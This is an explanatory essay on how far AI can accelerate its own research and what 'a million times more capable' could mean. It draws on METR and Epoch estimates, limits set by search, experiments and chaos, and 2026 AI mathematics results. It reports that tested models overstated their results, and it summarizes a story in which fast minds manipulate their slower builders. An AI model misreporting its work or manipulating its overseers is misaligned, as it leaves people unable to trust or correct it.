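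Employees give much higher figures than METR. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports that in a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate for an earlier model was a fourfold gain, and that Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower. If the figure of 12 were right but the company as a whole went only twice as fast, about 45 per cent of the work would have to be work that AI hadn't sped up at all. If that share stayed the same, even infinitely fast AI could make progress only 2.2 times as fast as it would be without AI. For the acceleration to continue, AI has to take over the slow tasks as well as speed up the fast ones.

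The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing no evidence of bottlenecks significant enough to prevent further progress, and Infobae reports that this refers to the next twelve months. METR was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, and also thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

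In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concludes that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can improve itself fully. He lists successive estimates of the speed-up of at least 1.5, then 1.7 and now 1.9. These estimates don't show that self-improvement is getting stronger, because the step from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data.

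*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test that points the other way. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

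The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks such failures won't last. In a passage quoted on Noahpinion, he argues that AI went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem in mathematics in about three years, and that AI research resembles mathematics in that people can check the answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. The comparison with mathematics fits some of the work, such as making code run faster. But a computer can check a proof in minutes, whereas finding out whether a new training method works on a large model takes a large training run.

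### Why the estimates disagree

METR measured people working with AI, whereas Epoch and OpenAI tested what AI could do on its own. METR's factor of two and Epoch's 15 per cent are compatible, because an AI assistant can double a laboratory's pace without being able to run the laboratory.

Progress can also speed up without the loop sustaining itself. While AI takes over a growing share of the research, progress accelerates because the workforce is growing, whatever the growth exponent. Once AI does all of it, the acceleration continues if the exponent is 1.2 and fades if it is 0.8. METR's finding is consistent with the early part of either case. Ord adds that even a growth rate climbing from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent a month would not show that capability will become infinite at some date, since such growth is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date.

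The two cases also differ very little at first. In the table near the start, efficiency after one year is 2.1 with an exponent of 1.2 and 1.9 with an exponent of 0.8. METR's plausible range for a single company's speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3, so a year of data this rough could not distinguish the two cases.

The largest source of disagreement is probably how much of the past progress to credit to researchers. Tadepalli's ratio of 1.07 compares gains in efficiency with growth in staff, but laboratories were also adding computing power. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. If computing power for experiments grew at that rate and mattered as much as staff, and σ was 1, then some of the past efficiency gains came from the added computing power, and the returns ratio falls from 1.07 to 0.82. In an explosion with a fixed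 number of chips, only the researchers' half of the input could grow, which halves the ratio to 0.41. The equal weights are invented, but they show how the same record can lead to an estimate far below the threshold. If better researchers can make do with fewer experiments, the original 1.07 is closer to the truth.

A laboratory could test this by giving some teams more AI labour and others more chips, with the other input unchanged, and comparing their progress. Ord proposes that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, and Tadepalli asks for better data on efficiency at the frontier. The companies already hold most of these numbers, but Anthropic's redactions show why they are reluctant to publish them.

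## What "a million times more capable" could mean

People who expect an intelligence explosion sometimes say it would end with machines a thousand or a million times more capable than we are. This means little unless they say what has increased. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes three ways a mind could be superior, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and improves as it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, even if it is no faster.

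Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power is growing about tenfold a year through higher spending, better chips and more efficient software. At that rate, it would grow a million-fold in about six years. A company could use the increase to run a mind faster, run more copies of it or build a better mind, and the results would be very different.

### A million times faster

A mind running at a million times human speed would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds. The more than 2,400 years from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing would pass in about 21 hours (Yudkowsky gives 20.9).

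To such a mind, the outside world would seem barely to move. If you took ten seconds to ask it a question, it would wait nearly four months of its own time for you to finish. Some laboratories make proteins to order in 72 hours, which it would experience as 8,200 years. It could avoid some of the waiting by working in a simulated world, but it would get a million times as much done only in work that needs nothing except thought.

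Speed also allows longer chains of reasoning. Human neurons fire around a hundred times a second, so anything you do in one second, such as recognizing a face, can take only about a hundred steps in a row, even if billions of neurons work side by side. Yudkowsky imagines people talking for 150,000 years without a break, making one remark every five seconds, for a total of about a trillion remarks. An ordinary processor in 2013 could carry out about 100 trillion operations one after another in a day. This shows how many steps computers have available for thoughts that build on earlier thoughts, though it doesn't show that the processor could think further than the speakers, because multiplying two numbers is much simpler than making a remark.

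Yudkowsky gives three physical reasons to think a million-fold speedup is possible. The table compares the brain's figures, multiplied by a million, with what physics or existing computers allow.

| Quantity | In the brain | Times a million | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing or switching rate | 2 to 200 a second | 2 million to 200 million a second | Billions a second in ordinary processors |
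| Signal speed | 1 to 100 metres a second | 1 million to 100 million metres a second | 300 million metres a second (light) |
| Operations on 20 watts, the brain's power supply | About 10^14 synaptic signals a second | 10^20 a second | 7 × 10^21 one-bit operations a second |

The last figure comes from thermodynamics. At room temperature, an irreversible operation on one bit of information gives off at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat, so 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 such operations per second. After a million-fold speedup, that would be enough for about 70 operations per synaptic signal.

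This is the weakest of the three reasons, because nobody knows how many one-bit operations equal one synaptic signal. Published estimates of how often a synapse is active also range from 0.003 to 10 times a second, so the 70 could be anything from 7 to 23,000. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) put a neuron's energy use at 10 million times the minimum, or more than a billion times if they count inhibition (signals that stop neurons from firing). But they call the gap "ostensible", since other evidence suggests evolution has made the brain very economical. The blogger Jacob Cannell thinks Yudkowsky is wrong. He argues that a synapse does a kind of analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a switch, and that most of the energy goes on moving signals around. A reply to him, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, supports Yudkowsky's main point.

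Suppose Cannell is right that a machine can't use less energy per thought than a brain does. A million-fold speedup would then need 20 megawatts, which a large data centre could supply, but the machine would be hard to cool because it would have to be small. Light is only about three million times as fast as signals in the fastest nerve fibres. If signals had to cross the machine as quickly, relative to its speed of thought, as they cross a brain along those fibres, it could be only three times as long as a brain. It would then have to get rid of several times as much heat per litre as the core of a typical nuclear power station. A thousand-fold speedup would be much easier, because it would take 20 kilowatts and the machine could be hundreds of metres long. The dispute over heat therefore matters for a million-fold speedup but not much for a thousand-fold one.

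### A million copies

A million copies of one researcher would do only 1,000 times as much research as the original if the duplication exponent, λ, is 0.5, and about 32,000 times as much if it is 0.75.

Making a mind faster usually helps more than adding the same multiple of minds, because some work has to happen in order. Suppose a project takes a million hours of human work, and in 1 per cent of it each step depends on the one before. A mind a million times as fast as a human's would finish in an hour. A million people would finish the other 99 per cent within an hour, but the sequential steps would still take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. A fast processor can also imitate many slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible.

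In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game over the internet against a World Team of more than 50,000 people. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, with advice from four young chess stars and another master. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human brains combine poorly, since one had beaten thousands. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, and accepted that this made the evidence much weaker.

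Copies of an AI might combine their work better than people do. One of Kasparov's opponents could analyse a position carefully but could share the analysis only in words, and most of the voters were not strong enough to add to it. If the players had been programs, the best one could have copied its skill to all the others. But copies of one mind are likely to have the same blind spots, which lowers λ.

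Yudkowsky argues that humanity applies very little of its brainpower to any one problem, so a million workers could matter even in a world of more than 8 billion people. Most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, go to meetings and spend their first two decades learning what others already know. He suspects that a well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as humanity devotes to improving AI. That is only a guess, because nobody has measured how efficiently scientists' brains work on science.

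Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparing machines with organizations, rather than as a multiple of human ability. They would call a system superintelligent if it reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system would also have to do so in a tenth of the time or less, and across virtually all fields. This standard is hard to test, but it is clear what would meet it.

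### Better minds

Quality has no unit. IQ can't provide one, because it only ranks people against each other.

The best-known difference in quality is the one between people and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky points out that no number of chimpanzees could replace a human researcher. He thinks they would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could pass skills directly from brain to brain for a million years. How many times cleverer a person is than a chimpanzee depends entirely on the task. A chimpanzee might well be better at finding fruit in a forest, but it scores zero at algebra, so no multiple of its score equals the human one.

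Brain size doesn't provide a unit of capability either. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference lies in how they work. Evolution can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so if a larger *Australopithecus* brain were all it took to make a human one, it would probably have evolved much sooner. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, was far more than twice as productive as an average scientist of his time, though his brain was roughly ordinary in size.

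Size still matters. Our ancestors' brains grew as their wiring improved. Brain tissue uses so much energy that their brains should have shrunk if better wiring had only let them do the same thinking more efficiently. Yudkowsky compares this to the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light. Better design apparently made each extra bit of brain more useful, so a machine that improved in both size and design might gain more than the sum of the two improvements made separately.

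One formal scale of general intelligence is the Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a guide. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle set, giving simpler tasks more weight. No one can calculate it exactly. The maximum score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need an impossible amount of computation. If an average person scores more than a millionth of that maximum, nothing could score a million times as high as that person.

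More capacity might not bring better thinking. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep, abstract models of the world partly because they can take in and give out so little information. A machine that can read several books in seconds may need abstractions less and so never learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to give machines at least some of our abstractions, though it isn't clear whether that is enough.

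### Ratings in chess and Go

Games are among the few activities in which people have recorded both skill and computing power for decades. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players. The gain in Go was 246 points, based on 104 observations since 1990. A million-fold increase is six tenfold increases, so at these rates it would add roughly 1,450 points in chess and 1,480 in Go.

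Elo ratings predict results. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the ratio of their expected scores is

10^(d/400)

with a draw counting as half a point for each side. The table applies this to a chess program that plays against its original self after a gain in computing power.

| Computing power | Rating gain | Expected score ratio | Expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
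| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80 |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,452 | 4,300 to 1 | 99.98 |

How much better a program gets with a million times the computing power depends on the measure. If it started at 2,000 points, its rating rises by 73 per cent. Its expected score against its original version doubles, from one half to almost one, the maximum. The ratio of the two versions' expected scores rises 4,300-fold. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain this ratio with a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to their strength and a draw decides the winner. The rating is the logarithm of the number of tickets, so a steady rise in rating means that the number of tickets keeps multiplying, in this case by four for every tenfold increase in computing power.

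Thompson and colleagues' figures mix better hardware with better programs, because later programs usually had both. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, which is close to the historical figure. But better software can also greatly improve play by itself. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program would have matched Kasparov on a single desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue was a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov, according to Yudkowsky, looked at about two. Kasparov nearly matched it, so the quality of his search must have made up for an enormous difference in speed.

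The straight line can't go on forever, because a program that played perfectly could not improve, and draws become more common as play gets better. Fogelson and colleagues cite experiments with simpler board games in which giving a program more computing power during play eventually stopped raising its rating. In chess, though, the computing power that programs used grew about 100 million-fold over the period, so a million-fold increase is well within the range already observed.

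Which scale to use depends on the goal. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can already beat the world champion, so a million times more computing power would be wasted on that goal. But every doubling may help in beating the best other program.

The same applies outside games. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 1 per cent of the steps in a task, and any mistake ruins the whole task. It has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. If its error rate drops to 0.1 per cent, its success rate per step rises only from 99 to 99.9 per cent, but it has the same chance of completing about 690 steps. An engineer who checks every step will hardly notice the improvement, but one who delegates whole projects can now delegate projects ten times as long. "A million times more capable" is ambiguous in the same way. Cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to a millionth of 1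 per cent would make the manageable task a million times as long, but would raise the success rate per step by only about one percentage point.

A steady trend can also take people by surprise if the level that matters to them lies far along it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an imaginary AI whose "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, it gets a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms the world. The numbers are only illustrative, since IQ points can't meaningfully triple.

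### Whether human minds are already complete

Some people think AI could exceed human intelligence only by being faster or more numerous. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He sees no reason to treat AI as a special technology because "we already have billions of humans" (quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*). Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) includes a "General Intelligence Theorem", under which any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. Egan's future therefore has fast computers full of human-level minds but no superintelligence.

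Yudkowsky traces the idea to a result in computer science. Given enough time, a simple machine that follows rules and writes on an endless tape can carry out any computation that any other computer can. Researchers call such a machine universal, and a person with a pencil and endless paper is universal too.

He replies that being universal in this sense is worth very little. Someone who has tried and failed to learn linear algebra could in principle simulate von Neumann's brain on paper, by following rules, without understanding the algebra that the simulated brain was doing. He adds that an immortal mouse would also count as universal. If a brain has about 10^14 synaptic signals a second and the person works out one signal a second, simulating one second of von Neumann's thought would take about three million years.

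Quality and speed differ in practice, even though this calculation might suggest that a slow mind could in principle do everything a better one does if it had long enough. Nobody has three million years, and a person who wanted to simulate a better mind would first need a complete description of it.

Deutsch's claim is stronger than the one about computation, because it concerns understanding, and people do understand things that no chimpanzee can. Yudkowsky accepts that every future technology we can imagine seems to be within human powers of abstraction. He fairly calls this weak evidence, since we could hardly name a technology that depended on ideas we can't grasp. He thinks the clearest step beyond us would be a mind that could rewrite its own code to represent each new problem in a suitable way. A person who struggles to picture ten-dimensional shapes has to use a visual system that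 evolved for three dimensions.

Even if Deutsch is right, his argument rules out only minds of superior quality. A million people who could each do a year's thinking in 31 seconds would still be unlike anything in history, even if none of them could understand anything we couldn't.

Others expect a ceiling because there are physical limits on how big and fast a computer can be. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later turned to brain research, makes this argument. These limits exist, but the table of brain speeds suggests that they are a long way above us.

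### Language and writing as one-time gains

Vinding suggests a different argument for a ceiling. If people did so much better than chimpanzees mostly because they began to share knowledge, that gain may be impossible to repeat.

Yudkowsky makes the best case for this view with a simple model in which a civilization's achievements depend on how much thinking its members can pool. A hundred million individuals who share nothing achieve no more than one of them could alone. If each can pool 1 per cent of their thinking, they achieve as much as a million minds working as one. Sharing the other 99 per cent would multiply their achievements by only another 100. In this model, a thousand machines that shared everything would achieve less than a hundred million people who shared 1 per cent.

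Even under the same model, the argument is weaker than it looks. A further gain of 100 times would be enormous by ordinary standards, and machines could add to it by copying themselves. The 1 per cent figure is also invented. Yudkowsky thinks people may be barely past the threshold, because they have to compress their thoughts into speech and can't copy a skill from one brain to another. But perfect sharing would add little if people already pool most of what matters.

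He also asks why, if language was the one great step, printing seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing. The comparison isn't conclusive, because printing arrived when there were already hundreds of millions of people, and the Industrial Revolution had other causes. His broader reply is more persuasive. Every invention is a one-time gain, yet new ones have kept coming. To expect these gains to stop at the human level, we would need some reason to think that a species so young had already crossed every important threshold. People can't add neurons at will, edit their own mental code or carry out a billion steps of reasoning without a mistake, and it would be odd if none of these abilities made much difference.

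## What such a mind could do with hard problems

The reason a problem is hard determines how much a mind a thousand or a million times more capable could achieve. Some problems have too many possible answers to check. Others require waiting for events that can't be rushed, such as a patient's recovery, or predicting systems in which tiny errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Some are hard only because nobody has had the right idea.

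### Blind search

A lock with n on-off switches that opens only when every switch is in the right position has 2^n settings. A burglar who can try every setting of 40 switches in a day could manage about 50 switches if he worked a thousand times as fast, because a thousand is about 2^10. If he worked a million times as fast, he could manage about 60, because a million is about 2^20. Being cleverer wouldn't help him, because a wrong setting gives no hint about the right one.

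Encryption relies on problems that remain impractical to solve even with much faster computers. A common type of key consists of 128 binary digits, and trying every key at a trillion a second would take about 10 billion billion years. A machine a million times as fast would still take 11 trillion years, roughly 800 times the age of the universe.

Few problems require as much blind search as the lock. A timetable or a sudoku has visible structure, and a method that uses this structure can skip most of the cases. The table starts with a problem of size 100 that someone can barely solve today and shows how large a problem the same person could solve with more thinking.

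| Steps the method needs | Size today | With 1,000 times the thinking | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 | 3,200 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2^√n | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| 1.31^n | 100 | 126 | 151 |
| 2^n | 100 | 110 | 120 |

Someone who knew only the method in the bottom row would gain far more from finding a better method than from a million times more thinking.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

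The best-studied problem of this kind is 3-SAT, which asks whether some set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. One such condition is "Alice comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays at home." Until this autumn, the fastest known method took about 1.31^n steps for n choices. Around 25 years ago, the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no method can lower the 1.31 below some fixed number greater than 1.

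On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time, which means its running time grows more slowly than any exponential, and that it can also count the solutions. OpenAI also produced a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit that still refutes the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organize an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams says he felt vindicated, while Impagliazzo says he would have preferred a human to find the disproof and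 explain it.

The practical consequences are small so far. The new algorithm is not fast enough to settle P versus NP, the more famous question of whether problems like 3-SAT can be solved in time that grows only as a power of n. A subexponential method can also be too slow to use at the sizes people care about. One that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, for example, would need about 2^100 steps for 1,000 choices. The result doesn't directly break existing encryption, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. The finding matters most to researchers who had shown that other problems must be hard if the hypothesis is true. Daniel Lokshtanov, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thinks about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

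The refutation also shows that the best known method for solving a problem is an unreliable guide to how hard the problem is. Most experts had thought 3-SAT was exponential, but it turned out not to be. The lock is a safer case, because it gives no information that a better method could use.

### Work that waits on the world

Suppose a share w of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, and the thinking that fills the rest becomes s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by

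1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Thinking 1,000,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times | 999 times |

If experiments take 10 per cent of a project's time and cannot be sped up, faster thinking can make the project at most ten times as fast. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a human would add very little over one that thinks a thousand times faster, unless experiments take well under 1 per cent of the time.

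Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. In a 2008 essay with that title, he argued that nobody could work out how the body ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature. Someone has to run experiments on cells, animals and people, and these take time however clever the experimenter is.

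Drug development supports his view. If a drug spends three years in the laboratory and seven in trials on people, instant thinking could cut the ten years to seven at best. Moderna finished designing its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so a designer a million times as fast would have saved two days. American regulators authorized the vaccine eleven months after Moderna finished the design.

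Choosing better drugs would help more than designing them faster. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If a better mind raised the success rate from one in ten to five in ten, the same trials would yield five times as many drugs, though each drug would still take seven years to test. Drugs that work well also need smaller trials. By a common rule of thumb, each group in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the size of the drug's effect in standard deviations. A weak drug with an effect of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group, while one with an effect of 0.8 needs 25.

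Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He listed five things that limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, human constraints (such as laws), and the laws of physics. He expected these to hold AI back a good deal at first, and AI to find ways around many of them later, for instance by designing better experiments. He forecast that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is a tenfold speedup, which is what the formula gives if a tenth of the work has to wait. Nobody can check the forecast yet, because the 5 to 10 years begin only when AI is powerful enough to do the research.

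Kelly and Amodei agree that experiments take time, but Amodei thinks a better mind could need fewer of them. This seems right for choosing drugs, but a better mind can't shorten a trial whose purpose is to learn whether patients are alive after five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts survival.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every d days, a forecast lasts for

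T = d × log₂(E/e)

days, where e is the error in the starting measurements and E is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times as precise would then add 20 days to the forecast, and measurements a million times as precise would add 40.

Thinking alone would add less. Halving the grid spacing in a weather model takes about 16 times as much computing, because the model has twice as many points in each of three dimensions and takes time steps half as long. A thousand times as much computing allows about 2.5 halvings, which would extend forecasts by 5 days if the error shrinks in line with the grid spacing. A million times as much allows five halvings, which would add 10 days. These gains are probably overestimates, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms.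 The meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated in 1969 that this limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks, however good the measurements are.

When a question can't be answered, a cleverer mind might still find a better one that can. For example, nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but an engineer who wants to prevent floods only needs to know how often heavy rain falls.

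### Learning more from less data

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story "That Alien Message" argues that a better mind needs fewer experiments. The stars begin to blink in patterns, and people work out that they are receiving pictures from another universe, one every few years. These people are somewhat cleverer than we are, and generations of their physicists study the pictures. They deduce much of the other universe's physics from a handful of frames. They also realize that they live in a computer simulation there, and that its builders think far more slowly than they do. By the time the builders notice anything unusual, the simulated people have learned to manipulate them. The simulated people represent a fast AI, and the builders represent us.

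Yudkowsky concluded from this that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. But considering a hypothesis is easier than confirming it. For an apple falling near the Earth, the predictions of relativity and Newton's theory differ by about one part in a billion, while a picture 1,000 pixels high can show only differences of about one part in a thousand. Any mind watching that apple could choose between the theories only by preferring the simpler one.

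Evidence can be much more valuable than speed. Each yes-or-no observation can at best halve the number of possibilities, so 20 well-chosen observations can do as much as a million-fold increase in blind search. Scientists rarely extract that much from their data. A biologist may measure thousands of genes and draw one conclusion, where a better mind might draw fifty.

The story depends on the few pictures containing what the physicists need. Kelly objects that in biology the existing data often lack what researchers need. The story could be right about physics and Kelly about biology, because a falling apple follows a simple law, whereas the body is the product of billions of years of accidents.

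### Problems that yield to insight

If a chessboard is missing two opposite corners, 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares cannot cover the remaining 62. A program that blindly tries arrangements would take a long time to establish this, and on a much larger board it could not finish in any practical amount of time. But the colours of the squares give a proof that takes a minute. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. The same proof works for any square board with an even number of squares on each side.

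The number of cases in a problem like this is a poor guide to what a better mind could do, because that mind may not need to search through them. Mathematics has many such problems, and a computer can check a finished proof without waiting for anything to happen in the world. Mathematics is therefore the best place to look for large returns to intelligence, and AI systems solved an unusually large number of open mathematical problems in 2026.

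### The AI mathematics of 2026

The results differ greatly in how much time, computing and human help they needed:

| Result | Time | Computing | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function (August) | A day and a half, after a failed first attempt | 31 million tokens, about 60 agents | Encouragement from a non-mathematician |
| Euler equations (September) | About 50 hours | Nearly 100 agents | Choice of problem |
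| Navier–Stokes equations (September) | 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean proof | 130 billion tokens, about 10,000 agents | Choice of problem, prompts, sharing ideas between groups of agents |
| OpenAI's October batch | Varied | On average, equal to about 3 hours of reasoning by public models | Choice of 4,000 problems |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | About six weeks from an important stepping stone | Undisclosed | Choice of approach |

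For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations could break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents proved that this can happen to a fluid that starts at rest, if a smooth force acts on it. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. It also gave agents an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. After agents solved the Euler problem, staff moved agents over from other famous problems and showed them the solution. Staff then used another AI system to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

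Chan and colleagues equate 500,000 tokens with a researcher's day. At that rate, 130 billion tokens in less than four days correspond to 260,000 working days, or about 1,000 years of one person's work, though the conversion is very rough. In November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. They had been working on related problems for about a year with the help of several AI models.

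The Riemann hypothesis, posed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, says that the important zeros of a function called the zeta function all lie on a single line. If it is true, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as mathematicians could hope. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he never expected to see even that in his lifetime. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had a proof of the full hypothesis and a generalized form by 16 November and published it four days later.

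According to Alpöge's statement in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right setting in which to try them on the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz called them "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing they used, according to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026).

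Most results were much cheaper. OpenAI gave its agents 4,000 open problems, and they solved at least 372, or about 9 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The company has not released data on the failures, so outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the agents fail to solve. An earlier batch of ten results, from August, used tokens that would cost about $2,000 in total, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. The expensive results should also get cheaper, since Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a $4 million effort today would cost about $1,000 in six years.

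### Persistence, breadth or new ideas

The agents must have had good judgement about which steps to try, because blind search can't explain these results. Even if every one of the 130 billion tokens in the Navier–Stokes effort had been a complete guess at the answer, the agents could have tried every combination of only about 37 yes-or-no choices, and a long proof involves thousands.

Given that judgement, persistence clearly helped. Claude's work on the zeta function began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner urged it on, mostly with messages such as "keep going", and it raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean relied even more on persistence.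 Anthropic had a team of agents do this by following the known proof closely, and they needed about six billion tokens and almost two weeks.

A laboratory can also pay for an AI to keep working on a problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 problems it attempted from mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, at a few hundred dollars each. On the harder ones, its success rate rose with the number of agents and the money spent, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*.

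Breadth of knowledge seems to have mattered at least as much. The August result on the zeta function combined recent work by two groups of mathematicians with a paper from 2000. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that the model used ideas from a distant part of mathematics. "The model did not invent something fundamentally new," says Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. In the same article, Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

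AI systems can share such prejudices. Anthropic thinks Claude may have been sceptical about the zeta function because it had learned from its training data how hard the open problems are. But Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) describes an agent that spent three and a half hours on an approach another copy of Claude had assigned to it. The agent found that the approach led nowhere, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't suggested.

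The Riemann proof is the best candidate for a new idea. It builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for a different number system using roots that repeat many times. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root, so Alpöge and Claude used a chain of transformations, each imitating one repetition. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and Alpöge expected that choice to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Thirty-five days before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and might be solved around 2050.

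Even this proof combined older ideas, as most human proofs do, and Alpöge chose the combination. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written, without AI, a draft proof of more than 900 pages that other mathematicians are still working through. If it holds up, the problem was within reach of one determined person. So the results of 2026 show that machines can have useful ideas far faster than mathematicians expected, but they are weaker evidence that machines can have ideas no human could have had.

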